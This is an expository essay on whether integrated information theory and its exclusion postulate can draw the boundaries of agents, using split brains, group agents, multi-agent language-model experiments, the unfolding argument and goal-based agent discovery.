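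Near-duplicates are as much of a problem for agents as for subjects. Without some rule, a person minus one hair would count as another agent. A weaker rule than exclusion would remove the duplicates by requiring a candidate to outscore only the sets that differ slightly from it. The nested sets of proteins in the yeast model were local maxima of roughly this kind. But someone would have to decide how large a difference counts as slight.

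### Joining two brains

If surgeons joined two people's brains one nerve fibre at a time, each brain would at first have far more integrated information than the pair. If the added fibres kept making the pair harder to partition, its integrated information would eventually exceed that of each brain. Under the exclusion postulate, the pair would then count as one whole instead of two.

The units from the earlier coin-toss example can stand in for the brains. AB is one brain and CD is the other. The two units in each brain share three results, and at first the brains are not linked. We then add links one at a time, each a new result shared by two units, first A and C, then B and D, A and D, and B and C. As before, a cut loses one bit for each result that both sides hold.

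| Links between the brains | Score of AB and of CD | Score of all four units | Wholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | AB and CD |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | AB and CD |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | AB and CD |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | All four |

As links are added, the score of the four units rises steadily and AB's score stays the same, but the number of wholes changes abruptly at the fourth link. That link adds no more shared information than the first did, but after it neither brain counts as a whole.

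At three links, AB, CD and the set of four tie, and the rule for overlapping ties rejects all three. The next best sets, ABD and ACD, score 2 each and overlap, so they drop out too. Five sets score 1, and each overlaps another, so no whole remains. Mørch finds it very counterintuitive that a run of ties could in principle destroy a large conscious system and leave only microscopic ones. Exact ties are unlikely in real brains, but the example shows how little the rule has to do with how integrated the system is, since the four units share more information at three links than at two.

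A sudden change in the number of agents is hard to accept. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) argues that the distinction between an agent and its environment can form gradually, through self-organisation. If fibres were added one by one between two people, each new fibre would presumably help them coordinate a little better. A researcher could report that growth by giving both scores, 3 and 2 or 3 and 4, but exclusion keeps only the identity of the higher-scoring candidate.

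### Dividing one brain

Surgeons have done something like the reverse by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that most directly connects the brain's two hemispheres. As Mørch describes the theory, the area spanning both hemispheres then has less integrated information than its left and right parts, so one subject becomes two.

The behaviour of these patients gives some support to that account. A patient may answer a question aloud, using the left hemisphere, while the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, points to a different answer. Yet Mørch notes that in other respects the hemispheres seem to share information. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who couldn't compare images on opposite sides of their visual field but could report what was on either side, in speech or with either hand.

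This evidence supports a partial division of information, which is compatible with one subject, two, or two that overlap. Some philosophers favour overlap, which exclusion forbids. They also favour it for Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head and brain. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. But two systems can exchange signals without sharing any units, so shared sight does not prove that the twins' experiences overlap. Nobody has calculated φ_s for the twins or for a divided brain, so these cases do not test exclusion.

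When we count agents by behaviour, the number may depend on the task. A split-brain patient walking across a room is one agent, but looks more like two when the patient says one thing and a hand does another. Exclusion, by contrast, gives one answer for the whole system at each moment.

### A status that depends on the surroundings

Mørch objects that exclusion makes consciousness depend on things outside the conscious system. She compares consciousness under exclusion to being the tallest person in a room, which someone can stop being when a taller person walks in, even though her own height hasn't changed. Consciousness does not seem to be like that. Lack of oxygen, for example, can end it only by changing the brain.

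Mørch's most vivid example is a grid of brains. Ten connected brains would have a much lower score than each brain alone. But the score of a suitable grid rises with its size, so after perhaps a trillion additions the grid would score higher than any brain in it. At that moment every brain in the grid would stop being conscious as a whole, even those too far away for a signal from the newest brain to have reached them. Tononi replied that noise in the connections would eventually stop added brains from raising the score. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that a grid of conscious elements simpler than brains might outscore its members in practice.

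Mørch does not think the problem is unique to integrated information theory. Most theories of consciousness have to give up one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems do not overlap, and that more fundamental properties constitute consciousness. Dropping exclusion would permit overlap but would not make integrated information intrinsic, because a candidate's score depends on the state of its background. She thinks the theory's best option may be to give up the third claim. Consciousness would then be something new that a system produces when its score becomes the highest.

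Barrett and colleagues reply that the theory calls consciousness "intrinsic" in the sense that it does not depend on any outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter can still affect whether it exists. Mørch had already suggested a similar reading in 2019, on which an experience exists for itself but may also depend on other things. This removes the contradiction between the theory's axioms but doesn't make the grid any easier to believe.

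The objection is stronger for agents than for subjects. Suppose the last brain to join the grid is on the other side of the planet from a woman whose brain is already in it. She still plans her dinner, buys the food and cooks it exactly as she would have otherwise. Exclusion implies that she has stopped being an agent, although she regulates her dealings with the world just as before. Parts do sometimes lose their independence to a larger whole, but one would expect that loss to show in what the parts do.

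### Wholes everywhere

Applied to all matter, exclusion divides the universe into wholes that never overlap. Barrett and colleagues describe these wholes as tiles that cover space and time without gaps, so that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one whole at any moment. Most tiles are tiny and have almost no structure, and the theory's defenders call them "ontological dust". Only a very complex arrangement of matter produces a tile with rich structure.

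There may be gaps. Mørch notes that an isolated electron may have no integrated information, and in the earlier example a unit that only receives signals belongs to no whole. But a real sensor has interacting parts, so at a finer grain it would probably break up into small wholes.

Barrett and colleagues do not regard the tiling as a problem. They suggest calling the dust "proto-conscious" and reserving the word "conscious" for wholes above some level of complexity. A theory of agency would need a similar but stricter threshold, since a molecule that scores higher than its neighbours has no goals. The tiling also divides a body unhelpfully. A robot's controller might be one tile, while its camera and wheels would be a great many others, with no tile corresponding to the whole robot.

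### Agents inside agents

Krakauer and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that individuality can come in degrees, appear at any level of organisation and be nested. Ants are individuals and so are their colonies. Viruses are a harder case, because a virus carries only a small genome and uses the machinery of the cell it infects. The active virus consists largely of parts that the cell's own genes encode, yet it replicates, adapts and has a lasting identity. The same proteins seem to belong to two individuals at once, but under exclusion they could belong to only one.

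Whether groups of people can be conscious is more controversial than these claims about biological individuals. Ned Block imagined a nation whose citizens each do the job of one neuron. If performing the right functions is enough for consciousness, the nation would be conscious as well as its citizens. Block took this as a reason to doubt that functions alone are enough. Eric Schwitzgebel instead concluded in 2015 that if physicalism is true, the United States is probably conscious. As Mørch summarises his argument, any functional property that could plausibly amount to consciousness also belongs to large systems that overlap our brains. Schwitzgebel considered avoiding this conclusion by appealing to exclusion, but found exclusion stipulative.

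François Kammerer replied that a physicalist can deny the conclusion by adopting an anti-nesting principle, under which a group is not conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to it. This rules out the group even if it is more integrated than its members. Exclusion would rule out the members in that case, so it keeps the United States from being conscious only as long as its citizens' brains are more integrated than the country is.

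In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), Christian List separates agency from consciousness. He accepts that corporations, courts and states can be agents, but tentatively argues that they are not conscious, partly because they would have too little integration under integrated information theory. If he is right, a low integration score is no evidence against agency, and exclusion can't be the rule for counting agents even if it is the right rule for counting conscious subjects.

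The case for group agents does not depend on integration. List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), discuss courts like this one, where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

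If the court votes on the two questions of fact and draws the conclusion itself, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. The court's position is consistent, but it does not match the majority opinion on every point. But if the judges vote without consulting each other, signals go only from them to the verdict, so the court as a whole has a φ_s of 0. Its φ_s could be above 0 only if signals also went back to the judges, for example if earlier verdicts constrained their votes.

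### Integrated information in human groups

Some groups of people are more tightly connected than that court, and Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, measured how much. They used proxies that require only a record of activity. For small groups, the score was

Φ_E = I(X_{t−τ}; X_t) − Σ I(M^k_{t−τ}; M^k_t),

where X is the state of the group, M^1 and M^2 are the two parts that the minimum partition produces, and τ is a time delay. Like the 2008 version of integrated information, it subtracts what the parts reveal about themselves from what the whole reveals about itself.

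The first study used 68 groups of four people, who worked on tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and copying text. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. Engel and Malone treated each person as a unit that is on while speaking or sending a message. For the groups that talked, they used a delay of two seconds, which gave the highest average Φ_E. Groups with higher Φ_E tended to have higher collective intelligence, a weighted average of their results on all the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so Φ_E accounted for about 14% of the variation in collective intelligence. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.29.

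They then studied the edit histories of 999 important Wikipedia articles, treating each editor as a unit. These groups were too large for the same method, so they used a different proxy, Φ_AR, and cut every group into single editors instead of searching for the minimum partition. Groups that produced better articles had higher Φ_AR, even after adjusting for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor. In about a fifth of cases the calculation failed or gave an impossible value, so they removed the least variable editors until it worked.

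Their third study sampled 100 machines at a time from the traffic on one internet link. Φ_AR rose over six years with three of the four methods of choosing machines, but not with completely random selection. The study had no measure of performance to compare with Φ_AR.

Engel and Malone recognise that a simpler measure, such as how evenly the members take part, might predict performance equally well. Their formula can also give coordinated behaviour a negative score. If two people take strictly alternating turns, the pair's past predicts its present perfectly, providing 1 bit of information. Each person's own past also provides 1 bit about that person's present, so Φ_E is 1 − 2, or −1.

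The correlations suggest that the measure captures something useful about teamwork. They do not show that a team is one agent, because Engel and Malone scored each group without comparing its score with those of other possible boundaries. To apply exclusion, they would have to compare the team with its members' brains on the same measure, but a record of who spoke when contains no data about brains.

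### A group of language-model agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked more directly whether a group is an integrated collective or a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. They did not know how many agents there were or what the others had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

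Agents do badly in this game when they all think alike. If the target is 57 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50. If they all respond by guessing 6, the total is 60, and they can alternate between the two totals indefinitely. To reach the target, they need to make different guesses, for instance with seven agents guessing 6 and three guessing 5.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules. Another gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The last combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the tests for a collective was

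S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),

where V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their predictions are added together. Another test looked for information about a pair's joint future that neither agent provided alone.

Both tests found evidence of such "synergy" under all three prompts, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the test based on S, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, no more than one would expect by chance. The combined result was highly significant, so the method may be able to detect a tendency across hundreds of groups but not to determine whether a particular group is a collective.

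The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. After Riedl corrected for trends and bias, sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents received this instruction. With it, the agents also differed from one another more consistently. But three agents predicted the error no better than the best two of them, so the stability came from alignment between pairs and not from anything that required all three. The instruction did not significantly change how often groups found the target. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, which is information that several agents share.

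S, like Φ_E, penalises redundancy. If all ten agents moved up and down together, the group's error would predict its next error perfectly, but so would each agent's guess, so S would be 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish redundancy, or "integration-as-oneness", from synergy, which is cooperation between parts that contribute different things. A team with a good division of labour would act as one in the sense of synergy, while ten agents in lockstep would do so in the sense of redundancy and fail the game.

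Riedl and Rosas present the 2025 results as confirmation that synergy emerges in these groups, but those results are not an independent check because Riedl ran the original experiment. That experiment used only one game. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop oscillating.

Unlike exclusion, this approach lets several levels count at once, since synergy at one level does not cancel synergy at another. Riedl and Rosas apply the same analysis to components inside one language model, to groups of models, and to teams of people and AI systems. But the approach does not draw boundaries. Riedl calculated scores for every pair and every set of three, then used the median to describe each group of ten, so a tightly coordinated subgroup of four could have gone undetected.

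## Whether the boundary marks a real agent

A researcher who has chosen the units and found a boundary still has to ask whether it marks anything real. People in this debate have meant at least four things by "real". A real boundary might be one that exists whether or not anyone observes the system, one that stays the same when the system is redescribed, so that two people who label its states differently still find the same boundary, one that helps predict what the system will do, or one that agrees with other signs that an agent is present.

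Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, propose eight such signs. On their account, an organism causes its own actions to the extent that it keeps itself physically distinct from its surroundings, persists, generates activity from within and works as an integrated whole. The other four signs are indeterminacy at the lowest physical level, the possibility of realising the same system in different physical ways, a history that shapes behaviour, and norms that belong to the agent as a whole. Each sign is necessary and comes in degrees. Even a perfect measure of integration would cover only one of the eight.

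### Three views of the boundary

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, in *Only what exists can cause*. They argue that a table exists for someone who can see or move it, but that not everything can exist only for an observer, because the observer has to exist first. Each of us also knows immediately that our own experience exists. Something must therefore exist for itself, and there must be a reason why it has one border and not another. Their reason is that, among overlapping candidates, the one that exists is the one that exists most, as measured by φ_s. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar regress argument but leave open where the border falls.

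On this view, only a complex can properly cause anything, and a complex that produces effects outside itself is an "autonomous agent". When a woman raises her hand to ask a question, the causal chain begins in the complex that underlies her decision, so she is the one who raised it. If a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises her hand while she is deeply asleep, the chain begins among many tiny complexes, so no agent raised it. This is a case of "dust causing dust", as is a rock rolling downhill into an empty car.

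This view fits some other signs of agency poorly. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues expect a person's complex to lie mainly in the back and centre of the cerebral cortex. They think the body probably scores higher than most sets that overlap it, such as the body without a few organs or the body plus some clothes. But they expect the complex in the cortex to score much higher than the body, so on their view the body exists only for observers. Potter and Mitchell argue against placing the cause of an action in one part of an organism, because the explanation then leaves out the organism as a whole. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. It should concern a biologist who wants to know what the organism did, though not someone who identifies herself with her experience.

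The boundary could instead be a useful causal description, with no claim about what exists for itself. Keith Farnsworth takes this approach in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*. He holds that an autonomous agent needs both organisational closure, meaning that interactions among its parts produce the form of the whole, and a goal embodied in its own structure. A whirlpool has closure but no goal. Integrated information may help measure how far a causal network works as a whole, which is relevant to closure. Farnsworth attributes intention and selfhood to the whole organism, where its highest level of control lies, rather than to a region of the brain.

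Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, also make a more modest claim about agency. They describe agents as local maxima of integrated information or of some other measure of autonomy, and treat exclusion as an extra condition that belongs to the theory of consciousness. The choice matters for a person, whose body may be a local maximum even if a region of cortex has the highest score.

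A sceptic could argue that the boundary is a product of the modeller's choices, and Barrett and colleagues supply much of the case for this. Researchers have calculated boundaries only in models whose units they assumed to be indivisible, whereas a neuron has parts, down to single particles. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the right grain, but Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to carry out the search. Until someone does, the published boundaries describe only models. A defender could reply that a centre of mass also depends on which objects a physicist includes, but is still real. However, the physicist chooses the objects before calculating their centre of mass, whereas the theory uses the boundary to determine which units belong to the agent.

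### Two devices with the same output

Systems that behave alike but are wired differently are a good test of all three views. One example is a pair of devices, each with two units, A and B, and a lamp that is lit whenever B is on. In the first device, called the loop, each step sets A to the opposite of B's previous state and B to A's previous state. In the second, called the counter, A flips at every step, and B flips if A was on. Both devices start with both units off.

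| | Loop | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A over four steps | Off, on, on, off | Off, on, off, on |
| B and the lamp over four steps | Off, off, on, on | Off, off, on, on |
| Complexes in IIT 4.0 | A and B together, scoring 2 | A alone and B alone, scoring 1 each |
| The lamp, if A sticks at "off" while the lamp is lit | Goes out | Stays lit |

Someone who only watches the lamps cannot tell the devices apart. The boundaries differ because A receives no signals from B in the counter. (Both devices are deterministic, so under the revision by Mayner and colleagues neither would contain a complex.)

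On the first view, the loop is one entity and the counter is two, whatever their lamps do. The last row of the table gives the second view some support, since the difference in wiring shows up when part of a device fails. But the boundary is at best a summary of the transition table, which already predicts the effect of every failure more precisely than the boundary can.

Boundaries depend on descriptions, but some descriptions leave out facts that an experiment could reveal. The sceptic can point out that both devices go through four states in a fixed order, so if we number the states from 1 to 4, the two descriptions are identical and there is no boundary to find. But numbering the states discards the information about what happens when A sticks.

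Albantakis and Tononi made this comparison systematically for systems of three units that can each be on or off. There are 40,320 such systems in which every state has exactly one predecessor, and 5,040 of these pass through all eight states before repeating. These 5,040 systems are equally predictable, because the current state of each gives 3 bits of information about its next state, and a researcher could work out the transition table of any of them just by watching it. But they differ in how much their parts specify about one another, and some have no integration at all. Albantakis and Tononi used a simplified measure of integration, so their results do not show which of these systems would be complexes in IIT 4.0.

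They also compared each of the 40,320 systems with the one that runs through the same states in reverse. In more than half of the pairs, the two systems differed in integration, in the total information their parts specified, or both. Running the states in reverse usually requires different mechanisms.

### Relabelling an agent and its environment

Hanson and Walker draw the opposite conclusion from such pairs in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019). They compare systems that go through equivalent sequences of states, one with Φ above 0 and the other with Φ of 0, and ask what the first could experience that the second does not. They argue that any measure of consciousness should depend only on which state follows which, not on how a machine implements the sequence.

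Their later paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), includes a circuit for a "conscious tollbooth". They start with a cycle of eight states, 000, 110, 010, 101, 111, 011, 001 and 100, and derive the logic that three units need to follow it. The resulting circuit contains feedback. An ordinary binary counter also cycles through eight states, but its signals run only one way. Its first unit flips at every step, its second flips when the first is on, and its third flips when both others are on.

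An example in *Causal Composition* shows what this comparison leaves out. Three units, A, B and C, represent a hypothetical agent, and a fourth, E, represents its environment. Together, the four units pass through all 16 of their joint states in one cycle. If E is held fixed in either of its states, A, B and C pass through all eight of their joint states.

Albantakis and Tononi first rearrange the order of the 16 joint states. The system still goes through a cycle of 16 states, so the cycle alone looks the same as before. But with E held fixed, some states of A, B and C now lead to the same next state. B alternates between on and off, and the other units no longer affect it. It has become a background condition for them, and the original division between agent and environment is gone.

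Albantakis and Tononi then return to the original setup and rearrange only the eight states of A, B and C, leaving E's rule and connections alone. The agent by itself still has an equivalent cycle, but the four units together behave differently because E responds to particular units, which now send different signals. Restoring the joint cycle requires changing E as well. An evolving organism has little control over how its environment works, so two networks that are equivalent in isolation may not be equally useful to it. Even when E changes to match, smaller groups such as A and B behave differently, and the boundary may still disappear.

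The same point holds for the loop and the counter if we move the lamp from B to A. The counter's lamp then switches at every step, while the loop's lamp still stays lit for two steps at a time.

When the units have their own connections to the world, relabelling their joint states is therefore more than a change of words. A boundary can be real even if relabelling does not preserve it. But this answer assumes that the researcher already knows which physical things are the units, so it does not help in choosing the grain.

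### Unfolding a network

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned the problem of equivalent systems into a dilemma they called the unfolding argument. A feed-forward network, in which no signal returns to where it started, can have the same inputs and outputs as a network with loops. Scientists learn about consciousness from what people report and do, so this evidence can't show that one network is conscious and the other isn't. A theory that says both are conscious is wrong to require loops for consciousness. If it says that only the network with loops is conscious, experiments that rely on reports and behavior can't test it.

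A memory unit shows how unfolding works. The unit turns on when its input first turns on, then stays on by sending a signal to itself. While the unit and its input are both off, the unit has a φ_s of 1. We can replace it with a chain of units that store past inputs, plus an output unit that turns on if the current input or any stored one is on. With 99 storage units, the replacement matches the original for 100 inputs, after which it begins to lose the earliest ones. No unit in the replacement can affect itself, even indirectly, so every candidate has a φ_s of 0.

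Albantakis and colleagues accept that a feed-forward system can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent system with discrete states, and conclude that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is conscious. They also describe three small systems that perform the same coin-counting task but divide into complexes differently. In one, unit A sends signals to B and C and receives none, so the three units form two complexes.

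Defenders of the theory say it should be tested first on human brains, where each of us knows that experience is present. *Only what exists can cause* gives the example of the cerebellum, which has many more neurons than the cortex but is largely modular and feed-forward. People can lose it without any direct effect on their consciousness, as the theory would predict. This is evidence about consciousness, although it does not show what an unfolded copy of a conscious brain would experience. It offers less support for a boundary around an agent, because damage to the cerebellum makes movements clumsy, which shows that a part of the brain can matter a great deal to action without belonging to the complex.

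Marius Usher objected in 2021 that the equivalence covers fixed relations between inputs and outputs, but not how a network responds to changes in its structure. The memory unit example supports this. Switching off the original unit erases its record that the input was ever on, but if we switch off the chain's output unit, it turns on again at the next step because the stored inputs are still there. Hanson and Walker also acknowledge that some computations cannot be represented efficiently without feedback. A network with loops can therefore be much smaller than one without them, or fail in a different way, and both differences may matter to an organism.

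Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that theories of consciousness based on function, like those based on causal structure, have trouble being both falsifiable and non-trivial. If he is right, the unfolding argument gives no reason to prefer function as a basis for consciousness, but a boundary drawn by integration remains just as hard to test.

The argument is harder to answer for agency than for consciousness. We can at least imagine two systems that behave identically although only one has experiences. It is much less clear what it would mean for only one of them to be an agent if both find food, avoid danger and repair damage in exactly the same way. Anyone who claims this has to explain what agency adds to that behavior.

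### A computer that simulates a network

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, test the theory on a simple computer that simulates a smaller system. *Only what exists can cause* gives the numbers:

| | Original system | Computer that simulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ_s of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
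| Complexes | All four gates together | Separate parts, such as the clock and memory registers |

The computer does everything the original system does, but it does not have the same boundary. Tononi and Koch already thought in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulating a human brain would probably break up into many small complexes, because each component has only a few inputs and outputs. Findlay and colleagues' calculation confirms this idea for a small computer, and they argue that its complexes would be the same whatever system it simulated.

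According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a human brain, so the material does not determine whether a system is conscious. *Only what exists can cause* leaves aside fully neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the physical arrangement of neurons.

Functionalists have replied that "simulation is not instantiation" is not an argument by itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* holds that a critic must name the structure that the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. Findlay and colleagues name the missing structure, a complex like that of the original system, but whether consciousness requires such a structure is disputed.

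A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), compares consciousness with photosynthesis. A simulated leaf produces no glucose, because the computer's components do not respond to light and chemicals as chloroplasts do. Consciousness might likewise depend on underlying chemistry, or it might depend only on organisation at a larger scale. If it depends only on organisation, we would have to ask whether the computer has that organisation at the right grain.

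Agency seems less like glucose. A computer that simulates a chess player makes real chess moves, and if we connect it to a motor it can open a real door. *Only what exists can cause* notes, in describing the view it opposes, that an autonomous robot's decisions cannot sensibly be explained by its transistors alone, because the explanation lies in its program. But changing the program does not change the complexes of Findlay and colleagues' computer, so the boundaries of those complexes cannot show whether the computer is steering a robot towards food or printing a calendar.

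### Large grids of logic gates

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that very simple systems can have enormous amounts of integrated information (Φ). As Barrett and colleagues restate his example, a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours, has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive. If Φ measures how conscious something is, a large enough inactive grid would be more conscious than a person.

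Barrett and colleagues reply that a single value of Φ does not measure how conscious a system is overall. They propose three quantities, and apply them to the inactive grid:

| Quantity | What it would describe | Inactive grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average Φ over a period | Intensity of experience | High |
| Variation in the causal structure over that period | How much the contents of experience change | 0 |
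| Complexity of the causal structure | How varied those contents are | Minimal |

On this account, the grid would experience an empty space and no passage of time when someone first assembled it. It would have no further experiences while it stayed inactive. Barrett and colleagues admit that even this much consciousness may seem implausible, but they consider it a smaller problem than unlimited consciousness.

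The reply is strongest when the grid is inactive. If someone kept disturbing the gates at random, the causal structure would presumably vary too, and only its low complexity would keep the grid from counting as highly conscious. Barrett and colleagues also give up some of what Φ was supposed to provide, since they say it is unclear which aspect of experience it captures. Albantakis and colleagues are more willing to accept the original result, suggesting that a system that has stopped changing may be dynamically "dead" while experiencing "pure presence".

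IIT 4.0 compares candidate systems by φ_s, so an enormous Φ would not help the grid qualify as a complex. The grid must be a complex to have any experience, but Mayeux's ring shows that very large systems with simple, repetitive wiring can be complexes. The revision by Mayner and colleagues would exclude a grid of deterministic gates, but not necessarily a noisy one.

The richness of the grid's experience hardly matters for agency. An inactive grid does nothing and pursues no goals, so it fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of asymmetry and normativity. It also lacks the internal activity that Potter and Mitchell require. They note that the human brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during a demanding task.

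Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues could reply that the grid is not an autonomous agent either, because it produces no external effects. But we could give it one by connecting a gate to a door latch, so that a disturbance inside the grid opens the door. The cause would lie within a complex, so by their definition the grid would seem to have acted as an autonomous agent, although nothing about the door matters to it.

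Proponents of integrated information theory could also appeal to their view that reasons and decisions are parts of a complex's causal structure. *What we are is more than what we do* likewise says that true goals must be meaningful to the agent and show in its causal structure. A grid with a simple, uniform structure would presumably contain no goals. To use this idea, a researcher would need a way to recognise a goal in a causal structure. *Only what exists can cause* suggests that reasons are likely to be very complex parts of that structure, but complexity does not distinguish a goal from a detailed visual scene.

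### Finding agents by their goals

Another approach is to identify agents by their goals. Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act on them. He called this the intentional stance. By this standard, a network with loops and an unfolded copy are either both agents or both not, because the standard concerns what they do and not how they do it. It also allows agents within agents, since we can predict both a director and her company in this way.

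Something can produce a useful result without having a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. Dennett's answer to such cases was that we gain nothing by giving the rock a goal if we could already predict that it would stay put. *Discovering Agents* excludes the rock by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

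Their example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ice is slippery and sometimes sends it the other way. The chance of getting the cheese depends on both conditions:

| Chance of moving the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses left | Success if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
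| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right in the first case and left in the other two. A researcher changes the conditions, gives the mouse time to learn, and checks whether its choices change to match. A sudden change in a single trial would not be a fair test, because the mouse could not know about it. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

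A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that an AI system that learns by trial and error and then stops learning usually isn't an agent by itself, but forms one together with its training process.

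Integrated information would not draw a boundary around the thermostat and its designers. The designers affect the thermostat, but the combination scores 0 unless the thermostat also affects them. The loop and the counter each go through their cycles whatever their lamps do, so neither is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, even though the loop is a complex.

Their method also depends on a modeller's choices, because it needs a list of variables and a way to measure and set each of them. In the example, one variable stands for the mouse's decision. The method can show that the decision responds to where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse's whiskers belong to the agent.

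### A device that looks for food

We can now build a device for which integration and goals draw different lines. It chooses between two doors, one of which has food behind it, and it has five units:

- The motor opens the right-hand door when it is on and the left-hand door when it is off. If that door has food behind it, food drops into a tray one step later.
- The sensor turns on one step after food reaches the tray, and off one step after the food stops.
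- The memory unit stores the current choice of door, and the motor copies it.
- The last two units form a clock, with the same wiring as the loop. Once every four steps, when both clock units are off, the memory unit switches to the other door if the sensor is off.

Four steps are just long enough for the result of one choice to reach the sensor before the next check. Suppose someone reverses the motor, so that "on" now opens the left-hand door. The food stops, the sensor turns off, the memory unit switches at its next check, and the food returns. The device has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without help from its designers, so it counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

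Integrated information divides the device differently:

| Part | Complex in IIT 4.0 | Lasting change after someone reverses the motor |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Yes, scoring 2 | None |
| Memory unit | Yes, by itself, scoring 1 | Stores the opposite state |
| Motor | No | Takes the opposite state |
| Sensor | No | None, once the food returns |

Inside the device, signals run only from the clock and the sensor to the memory unit, and from there to the motor. They return to the sensor only through the tray. Adding the tray to the candidate completes this circuit, but the score is still 0 under Albantakis and colleagues' rule for the background. φ_s requires the connection from the sensor to the memory unit to matter to both the cause and the effect of the present state. It never matters to both, because the sensor affects the memory unit at only one step in four.

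The clock therefore scores highest, though it would keep the same time if there were no food. The clock is useful to the device, but someone could predict which door would open from knowing that the device looks for food, and not from knowing only the boundary around the clock.

Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept the device as an agent either, because its designer supplied the goal. We could try to give it a stake of its own by letting the food power the clock, so that the device would have to keep finding food to keep running. But the motor could still affect the clock only through the tray. As with the robot's wheels and camera, no boundary drawn by integrated information could enclose the whole device and leave its surroundings outside.
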